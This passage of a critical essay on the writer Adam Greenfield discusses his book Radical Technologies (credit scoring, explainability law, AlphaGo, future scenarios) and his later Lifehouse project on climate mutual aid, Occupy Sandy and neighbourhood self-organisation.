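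This conflates the demand for an explanation that the applicant can use with the demand for a full account of how the network works. The law already required the first in some places. American lenders have had to state their specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, a year before the interview. The regulation generally lets people contest fully automated decisions that seriously affect them and ask for a human to intervene.

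In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified how much a company has to explain about an automated decision, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how the credit agency had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

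In Greenfield's own example, a lender could meet this standard by resubmitting the same application in ordinary handwriting and seeing if the answer changed. It would not need to know what any part of the network was doing. The test could miss the role of handwriting if it mattered only in combination with a postcode, so that changing either alone made no difference, and a lender with several true explanations could choose the least embarrassing one. But the applicant would have something to dispute, which Greenfield said she would never have.

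Greenfield has been mostly right so far that no one can fully explain a large neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can identify only some of the internal features that a large model uses. He had called the justification for a network's output "irretrievable", which now looks too strong, since researchers can recover part of it. Large models are also far bigger than anything a lender needs. Many credit scores come from simple formulas, and the lender can read every weight.

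So I don't think his conclusion follows, even if large networks stay mostly opaque.

A bank can take responsibility for a decision and reverse it without tracing every step that led to it, as it always has with decisions made by its staff. "He looked shifty" is also a bad reason, and the kind that lets an officer turn people away for their race or class. A regulator can test a program for that kind of bias by running thousands of invented applicants through it, which is hardly practical with an officer.

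Greenfield returned to credit scores in February 2018 with an article for *The Atlantic* on China's "social credit" scheme. Nextgov reprinted it as *China's Dystopian Tech Could Be Contagious* (2018). In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) quoted, he warned that Western cities could easily do the same by combining the data that brokers already collect and making people's rights depend on what the data implied about their behaviour. The Chinese scheme was patchier than such accounts suggested. It has no single national score and relies heavily on official blacklists, for example of people who fail to obey court judgments. Greenfield should have been more cautious here, given his own rule about judging deployments instead of promises.

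### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and human control

The AI chapter contrasts two computer victories over human champions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Greenfield found this mechanical, and wrote that it did not feel like intelligence "because it isn't anything like intelligence". AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, troubled him much more. Taylor (2016) reports in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* that it beat Lee Sedol, the world's best Go player, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. When Lawrence mentioned the surprise at one of its moves, never before seen in a match, Greenfield answered that it "ought to scare us half to death".

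The two programs have more in common than this suggests, because AlphaGo also searched through possible moves. They differed mainly in how they evaluated a position. Deep Blue used criteria that its programmers and chess experts had largely worked out, while AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself.

Greenfield went on to say that AlphaGo and its successors were "designing their own core logics", so people were less and less the ones crafting the tools. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games, and MuZero, in 2019, learned without being given the rules. But DeepMind's researchers still chose the networks' structure, the search method and the goal of winning. The programs learned how to judge positions within that design, so he was right only if "core logics" means those judgments. His claim has since become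 more accurate. In 2025 DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to write and test programs. It found a faster way to do some of the calculations for training Gemini.

He expected machines to reach a human level of ability before long and found it hard to see how anyone could prevent this. In *artificial intelligence the eclipse of human discretion*, an extract published in the magazine *Purple*, Greenfield (2022) wrote that people had arrived at "the edge of the human". He worried about humans losing control, but in his account they give up their discretion gradually, as one institution after another hands its decisions to software, rather than losing it to a machine that resists its operators or seizes power. *The Technosceptic* says that AI will "pose an existential threat to humanity" and presents this as his argument, but the words are the magazine's,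 and his own remarks there are about the Next Rembrandt.

At Virtual Futures, Greenfield said he did not believe in a singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. He did expect machines to become sentient and to make art for something like pleasure, and he asked what place the law would give them "that is anything but slavery". Ludlam's one criticism of the book was that it only touched on fully realised AI, and he asked Greenfield to write a separate book on the subject.

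### Green Plenty and the other futures

Greenfield ends *Radical Technologies* with several possible futures, which he did not intend as predictions. In "Green Plenty", automation has freed people from most work and they live well within ecological limits. Giovagnoli describes the others. One is a widening spiral of decline, dystopian but still liveable. In "Stacks Plus", Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook dominate a world in which state and market are intertwined. "Perfect Harmony" takes this further, into an authoritarian order that runs on blockchains and planning algorithms and is closer to *Brave New World* than to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a last, unnamed scenario, civilisation collapses and its digital memory is lost.

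Ludlam describes Green Plenty as more or less "Fully Automated Luxury Communism", the idea that machines should do nearly all the work and everyone should share what they produce. But Greenfield told Lawrence that people were not ready for a life of full leisure. He said that he himself needed a project to feel good, and that the very rich people he knew were not happy. He compared the problem to obesity, which he blamed on cheap calories reaching a species that had evolved with scarcity. He also found the movement's rhetoric too tongue-in-cheek to take seriously.

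He expected people to call this sentimental, and it is not his best argument. Someone who no longer needs a job can still have a project, and may have more time for it. Rich people who are unhappy are also weak evidence about a society where everyone has enough. The book's stronger objection is that existing powers have repeatedly captured technologies meant to overturn them. If a few companies own the machines, automation could leave everyone else without wages or a share of the output. He therefore urged people on the left to learn how code, networks and corporate governance work, so that they could contest these systems.

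### The missing account of the human

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Steven Poole called it "tremendously intelligent and stylish", according to LSE Cities' *The Guardian Book of the Day* (2017). Ludlam praised its clarity, especially on the blockchain, and bought extra copies to press on people.

Public Seminar's review was also favourable on the whole. The reviewer thought Greenfield was strongest on inequality, where he had concrete evidence from the mines that supply cobalt and tin for smartphones and the Chinese factories where workers assemble the phones for appalling wages. The reviewer found him much weaker on "the human". When Greenfield says that Deep Blue is nothing like intelligence, or that a learning algorithm can go on learning indefinitely while ageing people struggle to, he shows that machines are different from people but not why the difference is bad. The reviewer also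 thought he had passed over writers such as Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, who question whether a sharp line separates humans from the rest of the world.

His remarks at Virtual Futures make the problem worse, because he said he had looked for something uniquely human and found "very little", since other species and complex systems do most of what people do. If so, it is hard to say what is lost at "the edge of the human". The criticism weakens his arguments about work and credit less. A cashier who cannot question a camera and an applicant who cannot appeal a refusal both lack power over decisions that affect them, which would be a fair complaint under any theory of human nature.

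Greenfield told Lawrence that other readers had said outright that the book was "under theorised" on what the human is. He called this "a fair critique" and hoped to address it fully in his next book, which was *Lifehouse* (2024).

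## Lifehouse, Lifepod and present work, 2018 to 2026

Greenfield's next book, *Lifehouse: Taking Care of Ourselves in a World on Fire*, published by Verso in July 2024, has little to do with computers. He argues that people should stop waiting for governments and companies to deal with climate breakdown and should prepare for it with their neighbours. He had promised to say more about what a human being is, but the book's four chapters cover the climate, mutual aid (help that people organise among themselves as equals, without the state or a charity in charge), local democracy and his plan for a neighbourhood building called a Lifehouse. The change of subject from *Radical Technologies* began in 2012, the year Urbanscale's client work ended.

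### Occupy Sandy

Hurricane Sandy flooded low-lying parts of New York on 29 October 2012 and left hundreds of thousands of households without power, heat or drinkable water. Within days, veterans of Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality, set up a relief network called Occupy Sandy. Greenfield volunteered at its hub in the Church of St Luke and St Matthew in Brooklyn, and Frontier Magazine's *Shelter in Place* traces the book to his experience there. He broke down boxes, greeted newcomers and helped pass bags along a line of people into the pews, which served as a warehouse.

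He then spent two weeks charting how the place worked. In *A Diagram of Occupy Sandy*, Greenfield describes a newcomer writing her name on a strip of tape, entering her skills in a database and hearing a short talk that stressed this was mutual aid, not charity. A communications team entered each request for help as a row in a shared spreadsheet. A hub claimed a request by colouring its row, then copied the details to an index card with the address on the front and a packing list on the back. Volunteers used the card to pack the shipment and send it out with a driver.

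Greenfield knew both the US Army and ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, and had rarely seen people organise so well so quickly. In early 2013, more than ten years before *Lifehouse*, he wanted to write the procedure down, as an information architect would, so that people elsewhere could copy it, perhaps as a case of equipment with laminated instructions taped inside the lid. He recognised that much of the knowledge was tacit and would not fit on a sheet. He also called for a permanent mutual-aid network in New York, because many people's emergencies would continue after the storm damage was gone.

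Accounts of Occupy Sandy often cite 60,000 volunteers and 20,000 meals a day, as Williams (2026) does in *Book review*. In *The Resilient Social Network*, a study for the Department of Homeland Security by Ambinder, Jennings and colleagues (2013), the two figures describe different moments. The 60,000 is an estimate from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, of the network's size at its peak. The meals figure comes from Occupy Sandy's Facebook page on 3 November 2012, when the network had about 700 volunteers. One organiser, Danielle Kohn, gave AlterNet (2012) lower estimates of 10,000 to 11,000 meals on 2 November and an expected 15,000 to 16,000 the next day. So 20,000 is plausible for a busy day early on, but it is the network's own figure, and there is no reason to treat it as an average for the whole relief effort.

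Greenfield called Occupy Sandy by far the most effective group at getting aid to people, ahead of FEMA and the Red Cross. The federal study does not establish this, because Ambinder and colleagues examined only Occupy Sandy. They found that it complemented a massive effort by other organisations and in some cases filled critical gaps. Occupy Sandy had more than four times as many volunteers as the Red Cross deployed, but in that comparison someone who sorted cans for an afternoon may count the same as someone who worked for weeks. The study is dated September 2013 but had only recently been released when Episcopal News Service's *Federal government studies Occupy Sandy movement* (2014) appeared in March. The study's description of how the hubs received newcomers, a process that took about 45 minutes, is adapted from Greenfield's diagram.

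### The doctorate and the title

By 2018 Greenfield was looking further back for models. He told Lynam that the city he grew up in had once had a parallel system of schools, health clinics, childcare groups, food co-ops and even housing that people had organised themselves. He blamed Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher for destroying such institutions, and said that the excitement of the early internet had kept people from noticing the loss. He assumed that these groups had shared the racism and sexism of their time, but he thought people would need their hard-won knowledge again.

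He pursued the subject as a doctoral student in sociology at the LSE. His page on the school's website lists his topic as "Beyond Hope: Collective Power and Mutual Care in the Long Emergency" and his supervisor as David Madden. He doesn't appear to have finished the doctorate. The page still lists him as a research student, and the biography on his podcast's site mentions his current post at the LSE but not a degree.

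The book was also called *Beyond Hope* until Verso's staff read the manuscript. In early 2024 Greenfield told The Tao of WAO, a podcast about technology and society, that the staff liked it more than they had expected to but thought nobody would buy a book with that title. He worried that the title *Lifehouse* would annoy readers, who would have to read about the Black Panthers and northern Syria before reaching about fifteen pages on Lifehouses near the end.

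### The case against hope

Greenfield uses the name "Long Emergency" for an extended period of climatic chaos that he thinks has already begun. In *Getting Beyond Hope* (2024), he reviews the usual ways of trying to stop the heating that causes it. A voter would have to find a candidate who puts the climate first. That candidate would have to win, keep her promises despite the oil companies' money, and find enough allies from other constituencies to form a majority. Shoppers and marchers have even less influence over the people who decide how much fuel to burn. So people hope that carbon markets will work, that the very rich will act out of self-interest, or that somebody in a garage will invent a way to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Greenfield objects that these hopes take up time people could spend preparing.

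In another extract, *Beyond Hope* (2024), Greenfield adds that these strategies, including voting, protest, sabotage and revolution, are all indirect, slow and dependent on the cooperation of strangers, and may achieve nothing. He argues that the remaining option is for people to act directly, where they live, without waiting for an institution to defend them.

The argument about time is weak against voting, which takes an hour or so every few years, though it has some force against a lifetime of campaigning. A bigger difficulty is that cutting emissions and preparing for heat serve different purposes. Greenfield admits that a Lifehouse could not save people from floodwater, a runaway wildfire or, if its cooling failed, a long spell of wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C. Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity, and above about 35°C sweating can no longer cool the body. How often people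 face such conditions depends on how much more the planet warms, so these limits are a good reason to keep pressing governments to cut emissions. Greenfield also recognises that his case may be uncomfortably compatible with an argument he expects from the fossil fuel industry, that it is too late to stop the heating and so pointless to restrain the companies.

Greenfield strongly dislikes being called a "doomer". He told The Tao of WAO that a patient needs an accurate diagnosis before she can consent to treatment, and that being in a lot of trouble is no reason to give up. Even if the whole economy stopped emitting carbon at once, he said, people would be dealing with the carbon already in the air for decades and possibly centuries. That is a sound argument for preparing, and it would hold even if conventional politics were working well.

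### From relief to self-government

Mutual aid after a disaster tends to fade once the power returns, so Greenfield looked for examples that had lasted longer. The Black Panther Party ran what it called survival programmes in neglected black neighbourhoods. Williams notes that free breakfasts for children were the largest, and that others provided dentistry, ambulances, shoes, plumbing and research into diseases that mainly affect black people. In Greece, volunteers opened free clinics and pharmacies during the financial crisis for people who could no longer get treatment. Greenfield calls help that becomes part of ordinary life "mutual care", his own term. He accepts that even these programmes were not designed to be permanent.

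Greenfield turned to Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist thinker, for a structure that might last. In Bookchin's proposal, which he called libertarian municipalism, the residents of each neighbourhood make decisions in a face-to-face assembly. The assemblies send delegates, bound by their instructions, to a confederation that handles matters affecting a wider area. Spanish activists influenced by such ideas won control of city halls in Barcelona and Madrid in 2015, but struggled to keep their open way of working once inside existing institutions.

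Rojava, a Kurdish-led region of northern Syria, went much further. The imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan had read Bookchin, and his followers set up assemblies at every level from the local commune to the canton. In 2018, Greenfield told Lynam that nobody could have guessed that books gathering dust in anarchist bookshops would inspire Kurdish women to seize power. But Rojava is a hard example for a neighbourhood elsewhere to follow, because it had its own army, oil wells and, for years, American military support.

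### How a Lifehouse would work

The idea for the building came from an exercise bike that squatters at C-Squat, on Avenue C in Manhattan, put on the pavement after Hurricane Sandy and wired to a battery and a row of phone chargers. Greenfield takes the story from *Ours to Lose*, Amy Starecheski's history of squatting in the area. People came to charge their phones, and some took a turn at pedalling. While they waited, they exchanged news about where to find other help, and after a while they came because everyone else was there.

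Greenfield wants every neighbourhood to have a place like this before the next disaster. It would store food, purify water, generate electricity and offer shelter from heat and cold. On ordinary days, neighbours could borrow tools there, leave their children or grow vegetables. Volunteers who know the area would staff it day and night. He thinks this would also help local assemblies, which have long had trouble getting tired people to attend. If the assembly met where they were already returning a dehumidifier or picking up a child, more of them might stay.

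He first published the plan in April 2023, after the columnist Simon Jenkins suggested new uses for Britain's roughly 51,000 churches, many of them nearly empty. In *From Churches to Lifehouses*, Greenfield proposed that communities take over underused churches. Each Lifehouse could keep its own customs, such as serving only vegan food, as long as they did not conflict with the principles of its network. By his account, a Church of England bishop responsible for church buildings and a Unitarian official contacted him, and the conversations were interesting but led to no definite plan. In the book he wrote that a Lifehouse did not have to be a church, and suggested that people might cut the chain on an abandoned school.

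The numbers in Greenfield's proposal need more work. He wants a Lifehouse every three or four city blocks in radius, and also one for every hundred or so households. But a circle with a three-block radius covers about 28 blocks, which in a dense city would hold thousands of households. Even if every church in Britain became a Lifehouse, each would serve about 550 of the country's roughly 28 million households.

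Staffing is harder still. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week. If a hundred households shared the work equally, each would owe about an hour and forty minutes every week, not counting time spent repairing equipment or attending assemblies. A larger catchment would reduce each household's share, but volunteers would be less likely to know the residents, and Greenfield wants them to.

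### Objections

Williams, who likes the book, points out that mutual aid comes with no legal rights or minimum standards, so someone it fails has no authority to appeal to. He says Greenfield knows this. Greenfield answers that the institutions that offer such rights are already failing people. That is often true, but a legal right can still be useful when an institution fails, because it gives people grounds to demand better. A network of Lifehouses could require its members to be inclusive and expel those that weren't, but the person they had turned away would still need a bed.

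In an April 2026 post, Greenfield (2026) described a case that supports this objection. A space near his home seemed to meet many of his criteria. It was non-commercial, people shared knowledge there, and it had hosted a free weekly dinner for years. But he found it so much a male preserve that he could not bear to be in it, and nobody had to break a rule for it to become that way. In 2018 he had praised "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", Jo Freeman's essay on how groups without formal rules hide the power of their informal leaders, and concluded that people are liberated by structure they have agreed on. The social rules of a Lifehouse therefore deserve at least as much attention as its solar panels.

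The supply of volunteers is also uncertain. Greenfield answers that the work feels wonderful, and reports that people at Occupy Sandy and the Greek clinics said so too. This may explain why people start volunteering. Ambinder and colleagues add that many joined Occupy Sandy because they had no work to go to, no television and little petrol, and a permanent Lifehouse could not rely on those conditions. Burnout is a particular risk for women, who already do most unpaid care. Greenfield recognises the risk but offers little beyond advising people to look after themselves.

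In early 2024 Greenfield visited Arcosanti, an experimental town in the Arizona desert that the architect Paolo Soleri planned for 5,000 people. He told The Tao of WAO that after more than fifty years of volunteer labour it housed about 50, had added nothing substantial since 1989, and paid its way largely by selling wind chimes and bells. He concluded that he should not try to control what other people made of the Lifehouse. That is sensible, but Arcosanti also suggests that enthusiasm and unpaid work may not be enough to build anything on the scale he wants.

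Finding the buildings could be just as difficult. Greenfield argued that neighbourhoods too expensive to have empty buildings don't need a Lifehouse, because the market already meets their needs. He overlooks poor tenants in these districts, who may live in the hottest flats and have nowhere else to go. Owners also tend to evict squatters once rents rise. City governments have an advantage because they already own libraries and schools. Barcelona has used such buildings, along with parks and gardens, to create more than 400 climate shelters. These shelters do not give residents the control Greenfield wants, but they count against his view that people can expect little from the state.

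Greenfield worries more that the state would attack a successful Lifehouse. In the book's last chapter, he recalls that Chicago inspectors threatened a youth centre with fines of up to $1,000 a day after it bought pizza for teenagers whom police had tear-gassed at a protest. He also expects violence from far-right groups, especially where a Lifehouse shelters refugees, and says communities must prepare to defend themselves, but gives little guidance on how. The danger is real, since arsonists set fire to the Brooklyn church two days before Christmas 2012. But the federal government's response to Occupy Sandy was mixed at worst. Ambinder and colleagues advised FEMA to work out how to coordinate with such groups, which might threaten their independence but is far from persecution.

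No one appears to have built a Lifehouse that meets Greenfield's full description, but parts of it are common. Williams says his own church has a food bank, a tool library, a vegetable garden and the largest solar array in its neighbourhood, although it could not explain any of this as a philosophy of mutual aid. Adding water storage and a battery to a place like that would be a much easier first step than occupying a derelict school.

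### Work in 2026

Greenfield now promotes these ideas mainly through a podcast, *Lifepod*, which he launched on 27 February 2026 after almost a year of work. In the first episode, he returns to Occupy Sandy and what it might teach people about surviving climate breakdown. The early guests were Valeria Graziano and Tom Medak of the Pirate Care collective, and Chris Smaje, the author of *Finding Lights in a Dark Age*, who argues for a move away from mostly urban life.

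In the same announcement, Greenfield said that the LSE's sociology department had appointed him a visiting professor until March 2027. In April, his Mastodon profile listed "new books forthcoming 2026", without titles.

Greenfield remains interested in technology that people can run for themselves. That month he praised Node Star, a project that publishes guides to building neighbourhood mesh networks, in which nearby devices pass messages to one another. He was more critical of design fiction, the practice of inventing imaginary products to make people think about the future. He wrote that it had done little to help people explore alternatives, and doubted that it had been useful even to companies. His own studio's Urbanflow concept for Helsinki had been close to design fiction.

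He seems to have said very little in public about generative AI since 2022. The Tao of WAO's page for his early 2024 interview links to a post of his on AI and pattern recognition, but the hosts left the subject for another conversation. In the extract from *Lifehouse* that Verso posted in July 2024, Greenfield says the hopes that are "killing us" include the idea that an "artificial sentience" might take over the economy and rescue people from their mistakes. He had earlier expected machines to reach human ability before long, and he does not withdraw that forecast here. He objects to waiting for a rescuer, whether a machine, a politician or an inventor.

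The book's last chapter also discusses facial recognition and software that looks for unusual behaviour in crowds, both older kinds of machine learning. Greenfield calls much of this technology "hugely overhyped" but thinks enough of it works to help a state break up groups of dissidents before they can act. His Mastodon posts from April 2026, as copied on the site Elektrine, cover influencers, science-fiction films and the safety of Tesla's door handles, but not generative AI.
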